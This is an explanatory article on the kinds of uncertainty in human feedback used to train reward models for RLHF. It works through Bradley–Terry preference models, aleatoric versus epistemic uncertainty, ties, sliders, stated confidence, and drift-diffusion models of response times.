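# Uncertainty in human feedback for reward learning, and which parts more data can reduce

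## Learning a reward from human answers, and three kinds of uncertainty

Reward learning from human feedback is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. People judge examples of what the system does, and a second program, the reward model, learns to produce scores that match their judgements. The developer then trains the system to earn high scores. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

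The judgements are uncertain in more than one way. A person may be torn between two replies, click the wrong button, or answer differently a week later. Even if everyone answered perfectly, the reward model would be trained on judgements of only a tiny sample of all possible replies. Developers can collect more feedback, but this is expensive and removes only some of the uncertainty.

### From a choice to a score

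Training usually starts with a person comparing two replies that a language model wrote to the same prompt and picking the better one. People find this easier than scoring replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a rater who may have no idea whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is still confident about which of two replies is more accurate.

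Suppose someone asks a question and gets two replies. Reply A is short and reply B is long. Suppose also that the scores which best describe this person's taste put A ahead of B by 0.85. This reward difference, written Δ, is the score of A minus the score of B. The number is invented, and it has no meaning until a formula ties it to behaviour. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

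P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 0.85 this gives 0.70, so the person picks the short reply about seven times in ten. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, Δ, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Δ represents how much better A is, but it also determines how reliably the person will choose A. Someone with a strong preference who clicks carelessly and someone with a mild preference who clicks carefully can produce the same record of choices, and the formula then assigns both the same Δ. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the model is useful because it yields a simple loss, not because it covers every source of variation in preferences.

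That loss is the quantity which training makes as small as possible. For each comparison, a program takes the probability that the current scores give to the choice the person actually made, and computes the negative logarithm of it:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply))) ]

Training then averages the loss over all comparisons, which makes the procedure logistic regression on reward differences. If the scores currently put Δ at 0.85, the loss is 0.36 when the person picks A and 1.20 when the person picks B. The size of the gradient is one minus the predicted probability of the chosen answer, so each choice of A pushes Δ up with a gradient of 0.30, and each choice of B pushes it down with a gradient of 0.70. When seven answers in ten favour A, those pushes cancel and Δ stays at 0.85, with an average loss of 0.61. No reward model can get a lower average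 loss on this pair, because the person sometimes picks A and sometimes picks B.

In practice, the reward model is rarely trained on many answers for the same pair, and there may be only one or none. The model is a neural network that scores any reply to any prompt, so its estimate of Δ for A and B comes mostly from other comparisons, including people's choices between short and long replies to other questions.

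Developers use a trained reward model's scores in two main ways. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO adjust the language model (the "policy") so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Best-of-N sampling generates N replies from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods search for high scores and will find replies whose scores are high by mistake, so errors matter more than their average size suggests. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, gives this as one reason to want such methods. The standard reward model outputs one number per reply, with no indication of how much evidence supports it.

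### The division by Metz and colleagues

The three-way division of this uncertainty comes from Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They surveyed 141 papers and proposed nine dimensions for classifying feedback and seven qualities that make feedback good. The division appears under one of these qualities, definiteness, which concerns how well a system's designers know the measurement they have taken, its context and its uncertainty.

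The definiteness of feedback is different from the certainty of the person giving it. Someone who picks A and marks "70% sure" on a slider is in doubt but has given highly definite feedback, more definite than that of someone who only clicks A, however sure the second person felt.

User uncertainty is the doubt of the person giving the feedback. It is explicit when the person is aware of the doubt and could quantify it. It is implicit when it shows in the person's behaviour, and Metz and colleagues give hesitation and correcting earlier feedback as examples. With replies A and B, the slider reading would express explicit uncertainty, and a twenty-second pause before clicking would be a sign of implicit uncertainty.

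They define systematic uncertainty as uncertainty "inherent in the system" and equate it with the irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty of the reward learning process. They give no example with the definition, but elsewhere in the paper they describe sources of error that fit it, such as labelling mistakes, poor sensor readings, and errors in turning a gesture or a spoken remark into a number. A person who hits B when they meant to click A also adds this kind of uncertainty.

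Model uncertainty is the reward model's uncertainty about human feedback, and it has two components. One is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which developers can reduce "by acquiring more data about the human via feedback". The other is irreducible. According to the paper, more information cannot reduce the uncertainty inherent in the human or the systematic uncertainty. Early in training, the comparisons might fit any Δ between 0 and 2.2 about equally well. Thousands of comparisons later, they might fit only values close to 0.85. The reward model would then have lost nearly all its epistemic uncertainty about this pair, but it would still predict a 30% chance that the person picks B.

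The three kinds of uncertainty overlap, so they can't be added up to a total. User uncertainty is defined by who has the doubt and can show it, noise in the feedback process by whether anything can remove it, and model uncertainty by whose predictions suffer. One event can therefore count under all three. Suppose a person finds A and B hard to separate. Their hesitation is user uncertainty. They then pick A on Monday and B on Thursday, which is noise in the feedback process. A reward model that has learnt everything there is to learn about this person still can't predict Friday's answer with more than 70% confidence, which is model uncertainty. The irreducible component of model uncertainty comes from the other two kinds in this way, and only the epistemic component comes from the reward model itself.

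### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the two terms by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can resolve it. Even the best model of the coin can only give probabilities, so uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric.

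A single predicted probability doesn't reveal which sort is present, and replies A and B show why. Write 1 when the person picks A and 0 when the person picks B. If the chance of A is p, the variance of the answer is p(1 − p). A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the variance of the next answer into two terms:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) over the plausible values of Δ + variance of p over those values

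The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. When Δ is known to be 0.85, p is 0.70 and the variance is 0.21, all of it aleatoric. Earlier in training, the evidence might fit Δ values of 0, 0.85 and 2.2 equally well. The corresponding chances of A are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Their average is again 0.70, so the total variance is again 0.21, but now about 0.183 of it is aleatoric and 0.027 is epistemic.

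If further comparisons then establish that Δ is 0.85, the epistemic term falls to zero, but the next answer to this pair is exactly as hard to predict as before. Accuracy at predicting individual human choices is therefore a poor guide to how much epistemic uncertainty remains. On a pair like this one, a perfect reward model predicts A every time and is wrong 30% of the time. The further comparisons do improve the estimate of Δ, which is what matters for training a policy, because the policy learns from scores rather than from predictions of individual choices.

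The same distinction explains an apparent conflict between two papers. *RewardUQ* treats reward models as free of aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Metz and colleagues treat part of model uncertainty as irreducible. In *RewardUQ* the scores are fixed, and randomness enters only when a score difference of 0.85 is turned into a choice of A or B. So the two papers mostly describe uncertainty about different things. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates uncertainty about an inferred quantity from uncertainty about a future observation. Uncertainty about Δ is the first kind and can in principle vanish if the Bradley–Terry model is right, but uncertainty about the next answer is the second kind and can't vanish as long as nothing else about the situation changes.

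The conflict is real when the reward model itself includes aleatoric uncertainty. Some researchers include it by letting the score of each reply vary at random around its mean. *RewardUQ* shows that this flattens the Bradley–Terry curve, so choice probabilities move towards 0.5 as the noise grows.

### The word "systematic"

Metz and colleagues use "systematic uncertainty" to mean irreducible noise, which is mostly what measurement science calls random error. Readers with a background in statistics or the natural sciences will probably take the phrase to mean nearly the opposite. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. Random error varies unpredictably over repeats, and its average is generally taken to be zero. If a kitchen scale's readings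 vary randomly by a few grams, averaging many of them removes the error, but averaging doesn't help if the scale always reads 50 grams too heavy.

Machine-learning terminology adds to the confusion. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "systematic" as another name for epistemic (reducible) uncertainty and "statistical" as another name for aleatoric uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing usage in physics and machine learning, traces part of the confusion to the word "model" and to differing ideas of what is uncertain. Haußmann and colleagues, whose usage is closest to the feedback framework's, call any uncertainty systematic if it persists with infinite data under unchanged assumptions. That category includes a detector's intrinsic noise, but also wrong modelling assumptions, which are epistemic.

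The plainer names are random error, for variation in answers that has no fixed direction, and consistent error, for mistakes that point the same way each time. Consistent error is not one of the three kinds of uncertainty. Metz and colleagues cover it separately in their list of qualities, which includes three requirements for feedback used to train a reward model. Precision means that feedback stays the same over repeated measurements. Unbiasedness means that it has low "systematic error", a term they use here in its ordinary statistical sense. Informativeness is how much a piece of feedback contributes to updating the reward model.

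These qualities only partly match the three kinds of uncertainty. Low precision is the observable effect of random error, which one can estimate by asking the same question several times. Feedback is informative if it reduces epistemic uncertainty. Bias corresponds to none of the three kinds. For example, if long replies impress people for reasons they would reject on reflection, people may feel no doubt, their answers may be perfectly repeatable, and the reward model may assign very high confidence to a wrong Δ. Metz and colleagues note that biases are hard even to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward, because there is nothing to compare it with.

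Two of the same researchers, Lindner and El-Assady, had made this point earlier in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022). They observed that most methods treat people as noisy but unbiased, and argued that realistic models would have to vary with the person, the context and the time. The Bradley–Terry model is usually fitted with one set of scores for everybody, so it does not vary with any of these.

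Disagreement between people also fits awkwardly into the three-way division of uncertainty. The framework covers it under a separate dimension, exclusivity, which records whether feedback comes from one source or several. There Metz and colleagues distinguish a real difference between two sources from the variance of one source over repeated measurements, but the three-way division does not include this distinction. A reward model trained on pooled answers can't make it either, because a population in which 70% of people always prefer A produces the same pooled share as a single person who picks A 70% of the time.

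### Three things that "more data" can mean

The claim that more data reduces some kinds of uncertainty but not others is ambiguous unless we specify the data, because "more data" can mean at least three different things.

A developer can buy new comparisons on prompts and replies that nobody has judged yet. These add data in regions where the reward model had little.

A developer can instead buy more answers to a comparison that someone has already judged. A hundred independent answers to A against B would estimate the 0.70 to within about nine percentage points, which corresponds to a Δ between about 0.45 and 1.3. They would show that the pair is a close call, which one answer can't do, but the next answer would still be only 70% predictable.

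Repeated judgments from one person measure how consistent that person is, while judgments from several people mix individual inconsistency with disagreement between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged some pairs of responses again in a second session and preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which is a small sample. MultiPref, a preference data set used in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four annotations for every comparison, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. The *ResponseRank* experiments keep one of the four at random for training, to imitate typical RLHF data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one data set with three to five annotators per pair and another in which most comparisons had a single labeller.

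With a fixed budget, labeling more items means collecting fewer labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied this trade-off on three collections of emotion labels, which are not reward-model data but involve the same choice. In one collection, the first additional label on an item lowered the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. The second label also helped less than the first in the other two. In a simulation, spreading the budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 settings tested, and the difference was significant in 14. The paper limits this finding to those collections, and the better choice would presumably differ if the aim were to measure the noise itself.

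The third option is to collect a new kind of information about the person or the outputs, such as how long the person took, how strong they say their preference is, what they know about the subject, or whether a factual claim in reply B is true. MultiPref, for example, records the time spent on each annotation and whether the stated preference was clear or slight.

New kinds of information can reduce uncertainty that more comparisons or repeats can't. Suppose the person in the example is in a hurry half the time, and then picks the short reply with probability 0.90. The rest of the time, the person has no preference and picks it with probability 0.50. The overall rate is still 0.70. With a reward model that uses only the replies, the variance of the next answer is 0.21, and no number of further comparisons or repeats will lower it. If the interface also records whether the person is in a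 hurry, the average variance drops to 0.17, because part of the seemingly irreducible noise came from a missing variable.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general point with a picture of two overlapping classes that become separable once the learner sees a second feature. They conclude that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting, and some critics question the distinction altogether. They also note that a learner with more features has more to fit, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. The developer then needs more ordinary comparisons to reduce the epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the reward model now has to learn two values of Δ, 2.2 and 0, instead of one.

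Metz and colleagues' claim that human and systematic uncertainty can't be reduced "with more information" is too strong as worded. It holds for more answers of the same kind, new or repeated, once the description of the person and the replies is fixed. Information that changes this description may reduce them. Whether more feedback helps therefore depends on the kind of uncertainty and on whether the feedback consists of new comparisons, repeated answers, or a new kind of information.

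## Doubt that people report

A person's report of how sure they are is new information that an interface can easily collect with an extra button or a slider. The developer then has to turn that report into something the loss can use, and the right way to do that depends on what the person meant.

### What "70% for A" can mean

Someone who marks 70% for reply A may mean that they are 70% sure A is the better reply. This is a degree of belief, and it makes sense only if the person could turn out to be wrong. They may instead mean that they like A somewhat more than B, which is a strength of preference, or that they would pick A in seven out of ten repetitions, which is a choice frequency. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the probability as the share of the whole population that prefers A, which nobody can report by introspection. They treat each annotator's answer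 as a random draw from that population.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't separate how strongly a person prefers a reply from how often they would pick it. This may be harmless when the choice is between a short and a long reply. But suppose someone asks for the correct dose of a medicine. Reply A gives 5 mg, reply B gives 50 mg, and the wrong dose would do serious harm. The person judging the replies half remembers 5 mg and is 70% sure of it. Their preference isn't mild, since the correct reply is far better than the other. Say that Δ is 4 if A is correct and −4 if B is. If asked repeatedly, they would pick A every time rather than 70% of the time, because their memory would be just as vague each time.

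These readings lead to very different estimates. A hundred clicks on A would push Δ up for as long as training continued. Treating the 70% as a choice probability gives a Δ of 0.85. Weighting the two possible values by the person's belief gives an expected reward difference of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6. None of these estimates shows that the true value is either 4 or −4, or that looking up the dose would settle which.

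### Ties and grades

The simplest way to record doubt is to let people answer "about the same". The usual threshold model, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, adds one number t to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − t)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ + t))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains t as a threshold of perception: a judge who perceives a difference smaller than t declares a tie. With t = 0.5 and Δ = 0.85, the probabilities are 0.59 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.21 for a tie (they sum to 1 before rounding). The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's answer. At these values, an answer of A pushes Δ up with a gradient of 0.41, an answer of B pushes it down with 0.79, and a tie, which always pulls Δ towards zero, pushes it down with 0.38.

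A single tie, though, barely distinguishes no preference from a mild one. With the same threshold, the chance of a tie is 0.24 when Δ is 0 and 0.21 when Δ is 0.85. A tie does make a large difference unlikely, since the chance falls to 0.02 when Δ is 4.

The choice of tie model matters even to developers who discard ties. In the threshold model, A wins 74% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, rather than 70%, so ordinary Bradley–Terry training on those comparisons would overestimate Δ as 1.05. Davidson's 1970 model keeps the ratio of A answers to B answers at e^Δ, so discarding ties doesn't cause this overestimate. Ties can be common enough for this to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks were ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties in the preference model and suggests human-labelled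 data with ties as a direction for future work.

A tie button also records two different judgements as the same answer. One person may have read both replies carefully and found them equally good, while another may not know which dose is correct. The threshold model draws Δ towards zero in both cases, which is badly wrong for the second person because only the first judged the replies equal. A separate "can't tell" button would distinguish these answers.

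Adding thresholds is enough to model graded answers such as "much better" and "slightly better". *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that the Rao–Kupper model is an ordered logit, the standard statistical model for ordered answers. With an added threshold at 2 for "much better" and Δ at 0.85, the person answers "A much better" 24% of the time and "A slightly better" 35% of the time. "Much better" pushes Δ up with a gradient of 0.76, and "slightly better" with a gradient of only 0.17. If Δ were already above 1.25, "slightly better" would push it down, because a person with such a strong preference should say "much better" more often.

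### Sliders

A slider lets people report finer grades of preference. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used sliders to learn rewards for robots. A person watches two robot trajectories and moves a slider between −1, a strong preference for one, and 1, a strong preference for the other. In the model, the slider position is proportional to the reward difference until it reaches the end of the bar. The reward difference at which this happens varies between people, so the algorithm estimates it along with the reward. Random noise then shifts the position, and the interface rounds it to the nearest step. If the only steps are −1, 0 and 1, the person can only choose one of the trajectories or report a tie.

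Without noise, a click on A shows only that Δ is at least zero, while a slider at 0.4 shows that Δ is 0.4 times the difference at which this person's slider reaches the end. The slider therefore measures strength of preference, and the person's doubt appears only as noise in its position.

In a driving simulation with ten features, sliders beat the three-way choice for every method of choosing questions. After 20 questions, the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with three-way choices under the best method, and 0.75 and 0.64 with random questions. Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which participants taught a robot how to serve a drink. Rewards learned from ten slider answers predicted the same person's further answers significantly better than those learned from ten three-way choices, but in the main comparison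 the further answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the slider. Participants did not rate the robot's final behaviour significantly differently between the two, and they found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive. The noise was also much larger than in the simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 0.1, which Wilde and colleagues take as a sign that their model of how people use sliders may be inaccurate.

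### Stated confidence as a soft label

If the person gives a probability q that A is better, the developer can put it directly into the loss in place of a click. This is called a soft label:

loss = −q log P(A) − (1 − q) log P(B)

Here P(A) and P(B) are the ordinary Bradley–Terry probabilities. The gradient with respect to Δ is the difference between q and P(A), so it is zero when they are equal, at Δ = log(q / (1 − q)). A single report of 70% gives Δ ≈ 0.85, while a single click never gives a finite estimate, because a larger Δ always fits it better.

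This works only if the person is calibrated, meaning they are right about 70% of the time when they say 70%. An overconfident person who says 90% in the same situation gives Δ = 2.2. A hundred such reports still give 2.2, because the error is in the same direction each time.

Soft labels can also give the wrong Δ when the person is calibrated. Suppose someone favours A on seven days out of ten, and each day reports 70% confidence in whichever reply they favour. On the days they favour B, the soft label for A is 0.3. The average label is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which gives Δ = 0.32. This counts the same noise twice, once in the varying choice and once in the stated confidence. To get a Δ of 0.85, the person has to report 70% for A every day, including the days when they lean towards B.

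Where the right answers are known, a developer can correct miscalibration by comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy and requires only that the curve never falls. They fitted the curve on 40% of their questions and tested it on the rest. Their analysis of individuals used the same curve for everyone, so it couldn't correct for one person being more overconfident than another. Developers can't fit such a curve for matters of taste, because there are no known right answers to compare with stated confidence.

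### Calibrating each person's words

Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, calibrate each person separately. In their method, Uncertainty-Unified Preference Learning, people compare two options and add one of four labels: very confident, confident, uncertain or very uncertain. The reward model is a Gaussian process, which gives every option an estimated reward and a variance. The probability of choosing A is

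P(A) = Φ(Δ / u)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve much like the Bradley–Terry one, and u is a number that depends on the label. With Δ at 0.85, the probability is 0.80 if u is 1 and 0.61 if u is 3. A larger u makes the click less informative. The model's prior, which pulls all rewards towards zero, then has more influence, so the estimated difference comes out smaller. By default, Peng and colleagues set the four values of u so that one "very confident" answer yields the largest estimated difference, "confident" two thirds of it, "uncertain" one third, and "very uncertain" almost nothing. The labels also change the reward model's variance, which falls most around options that people compared confidently.

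The calibration step replaces these default fractions. Each participant sees 50 pairs of options with the values of a known function, imagines that those values are their own rewards, and chooses the label they would use for each pair. If one participant says "confident" at much smaller gaps than another, the algorithm uses a different u for each person's "confident".

In three simulations, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.88, against 0.91, 0.80 and 0.73 for the best competing method in each. But the simulated users' labels came directly from the true reward differences, so this method received accurate information about the size of each difference, while the competing methods received only choices. The simulations therefore show how useful accurate reports would be, but they did not test whether people can give them.

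Eight people took part in the user studies and gave 20 comparisons per trial. In the first study, they rated the learned function 7.2 on average with calibrated labels, 5.0 with uncalibrated labels and 5.5 with no labels. Uncalibrated labels improved measured accuracy, though with a wide spread, but participants did not rate the result higher. In a task where a robot fetched an apple, the ratings were 7.5, 6.5 and 5.3, in the same order. Peng and colleagues conclude that participants differ in how they use "confident" and "uncertain", which seems right, although eight people is a small sample. Calibration also takes a lot of effort, since it uses 50 pairs, more than twice the 20 comparisons in a trial.

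This step calibrates how participants use the confidence labels. They read the hypothetical rewards off the screen, so the exercise can't detect someone who is wrong about what they want or about the facts. The method also assumes that doubt means the two rewards are close. In the medicine example, if someone honestly answered "very uncertain", the method would set Δ near zero when it is really 4 or −4. Peng and colleagues note that the method can also fail if people always choose "very confident", use the labels differently from task to task, or change their minds partway through.

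### Does stated confidence predict inconsistency?

Limited direct evidence suggests that people repeat strong preferences more consistently than slight ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The difference of 15 percentage points is in the expected direction but could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 11 points even before accounting for all the answers coming from only ten people.

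We can translate these rates into reward differences if we assume that all pairs within a group have the same choice probability, the two sessions are independent, and nobody switches to a tie. Someone who picks one response with probability p makes the same choice in both sessions with probability p² + (1 − p)². The "slightly better" rate then corresponds to a p of 0.71 and a reward difference Δ of about 0.9, and the "much better" rate to a p of 0.85 and a Δ of about 1.7. On this rough estimate, "slightly better" answers are noisy but still informative. The researchers dropped them because of their low consistency. Of the 673 judgments that expressed a preference, they trained and tested on only the 291 "much better" ones. A graded loss would have kept the other 382 and given them less influence.

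Some of the doubt people report seems to come from a conflict between two things they care about. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people compared pieces of music on quality and on how well each piece followed the instructions. The two judgments favoured the same piece in 3,309 votes and different pieces in 718, and average confidence was higher when the judgments agreed. Other people may have no stable preference to report, and their inconsistency may skew the ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that less consistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings.

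### Reducing doubt by informing the person

In the medicine example, new information can remove the kind of human uncertainty that Metz and colleagues call irreducible. Asking the person about the dose again would only produce another click on A, but showing them the package leaflet would remove their doubt. This uncertainty is epistemic, but it comes from a gap in the person's knowledge rather than the reward model's. Metz and colleagues' formal description allows for this because it includes a person's knowledge and exhaustion in the state in which they give feedback, and that state can change.

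Experiments with fact-checking support this. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and compared their answers with high-quality reference labels. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker the researchers had built had low confidence, unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time. A separate group, who saw the fact-checker's web search results and the quotations it had selected, were right 73.3% of the time. This group didn't see the fact-checker's verdict, but the gain came mainly from sentences where that verdict was correct. On those sentences, accuracy was 79.3% with the evidence and 71.3% without. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

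People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were not measurably more accurate overall than unassisted people. They reached about 85% when the fact-checker was right but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence in the form of search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to growing skill, so practice probably removed some of the same errors that evidence had removed earlier.

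Asking more people also helped. In the first round, taking the majority of about five and a half ratings per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Asking one badly informed person repeatedly wouldn't have the same benefit, because different people make different mistakes and some know or find facts that others don't.

Xu and colleagues tried a different kind of help on harder questions, including expert-level science and the detection of deception. They showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, rated most likely, each with a short explanation. On questions where the model had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. So most of the improvement came from people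 adopting correct suggestions, and there was little sign that they got better at catching errors. When the researchers instead split questions into smaller parts and gave people the parts where the model was least confident, accuracy rose by 25 points on a test about long texts but didn't change on any of the three deception tests.

Both experiments measured accuracy, so the effect on people's doubt is an inference. The difference between accuracy and doubt matters most when people can see the AI's verdict. Someone who accepts a wrong verdict may report more confidence than before, and with soft labels that confidence would move Δ further in the wrong direction. If many people see the same wrong verdict, their errors will also be correlated. Showing evidence without a verdict seems safer, at least for people new to the task.

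More information helps less when a person is comparing two pieces of music and one sounds better but the other follows the instructions more closely. The person may know everything relevant and still be torn. More time to think might settle the matter, or the developer could ask about quality and instructions separately, as *CMI-RewardBench* does, and record two clear judgments instead of one doubtful one. If the person must give a single overall verdict and is still torn, Metz and colleagues' claim holds, and the reward model should learn the doubt as a fact about the person's preference.

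## Response time and hesitation

People tend to take longer to choose between two replies when they are unsure. An interface can record that time automatically, whereas sliders and confidence labels require extra effort from the user. Of the implicit signs of user uncertainty, hesitation has the best-developed theory.

A long response time can have several causes. Metz and colleagues also list response time as a rough measure of how much mental effort a task demands. Someone who spends twenty seconds comparing two replies may find them about equally good, or may have spent fifteen of those seconds reading the longer one. To learn preferences from response times, a developer needs a model of how preferences affect decision times and a way to account for everything else that takes time.

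### The drift-diffusion model

The usual model comes from psychology. The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence:

1. The person takes in both options. This is the non-decision time, during which no evidence accumulates.
2. The balance of evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards A at a rate equal to the reward difference Δ (or towards B if Δ is negative), while random noise pushes it up and down. Over a time t, the noise adds a normally distributed amount with variance t.
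3. The person picks A when the balance reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. The decision time T is the time from the start of step 2 to this point.

If Δ is large, the balance reaches A's barrier quickly and almost every time. If Δ is small, noise does most of the work, so the decision takes longer and often goes the other way. The model gives simple formulas for both effects:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aΔ))

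average T = (a / Δ) × tanh(aΔ), or a² when Δ is 0

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with Δ multiplied by 2a, so a developer who ignores the times is doing ordinary reward modelling. If a is set to 1 for convenience, the pair of replies for which the person picks A 70% of the time has a Δ of 0.425 instead of 0.85, because the formula doubles Δ. The unit of time is arbitrary.

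Now write Y = 1 when the person picks A and Y = −1 when they pick B. The average of Y is tanh(aΔ), and dividing it by the average time leaves Δ/a. With a = 1:

Δ = average of Y / average of T

For the 70% pair, the average of Y is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and the average time is 0.94, so their ratio is about 0.425, as it should be.

### What a decision time adds to a choice

The formulas give these values for a = 1:

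| Δ | Chance of picking A | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of time | Information in the choice alone | Information in choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.425 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The last two columns show Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one answer contributes to an estimate of Δ. Doubling it improves the estimate as much as doubling the number of answers. In this model, the combined information in a choice and its time equals the mean decision time.

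Choices barely distinguish a Δ of 2 from a Δ of 3. In a hundred repeated answers, the person would pick B about twice in the first case and probably not at all in the second. But the mean decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. One answer with its time is as informative as about 7 answers without times when Δ is 2, and about 34 when Δ is 3. For the 70% pair, it is as informative as only 1.1 answers without times, and for an exact tie the time adds nothing.

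So response times help most when the person is hardly in doubt. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reaches the same conclusion by theory and simulation. Response times greatly improve estimates when preferences are strong, and add little but do no harm when they are weak. Its example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The choices are almost all the same, but a customer who skips instantly probably likes the product less than one who lingers. However, a single response time is weak evidence. When Δ is 2, the standard deviation is two thirds of the mean, so a developer can learn from response times only by combining many.

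Echenique, Fallah and Jordan point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) that, in this model, the choice and the decision time are independent once the drift and barrier are fixed. On the 70% pair, the less common choice, B, therefore takes as long on average as A. A slow response suggests that the pair is a close call, but not that the particular answer is wrong. It also doesn't make the person's next answer on the 70% pair more than 70% predictable. In this model, response times reduce epistemic uncertainty about Δ but not random error.

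Real behaviour sometimes departs from this. On difficult tasks, experimenters often find that errors are faster than correct answers. Psychologists account for this by letting the starting balance vary randomly between decisions, as if the person sometimes starts out leaning towards one side. Echenique and his co-authors prove that the ratio of average choice to average time still equals Δ/a in this extended model, provided the starting balance averages zero.

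### Learning a reward from choices and times

The ratio formula requires averages over many answers to the same pair, and a preference data set often has only one. Dividing each answer by its own time doesn't solve this, because a few very fast answers would dominate the result. Echenique and colleagues instead propose a loss that needs only one answer per pair:

loss = T × Δ² / 2 − Y × Δ

The loss's gradient is TΔ − Y, which averages zero exactly when Δ equals the average of Y divided by the average of T. These averages are over the whole data set, since the reward model has to fit all the pairs at once. In the basic drift-diffusion model, minimising this loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate.

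They tested the model on real choices between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. For each participant, they fitted it to 100 choices and predicted 40 others. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, less often than those of a model fitted to choices alone.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, take a different approach, beginning with a simpler loss, (Y − Δ × t)², where t is an estimate of the mean decision time for the pair. Any error in t directly distorts the estimate of Δ. Suppose the true Δ is 2, so that the true mean time is 0.48, but t is 0.40. The average of Y is 0.964, so the loss is smallest at an estimated Δ of 0.964 / 0.40 = 2.41.

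They therefore add a correction:

loss = (Y − (T − t) × r − Δ × t)²

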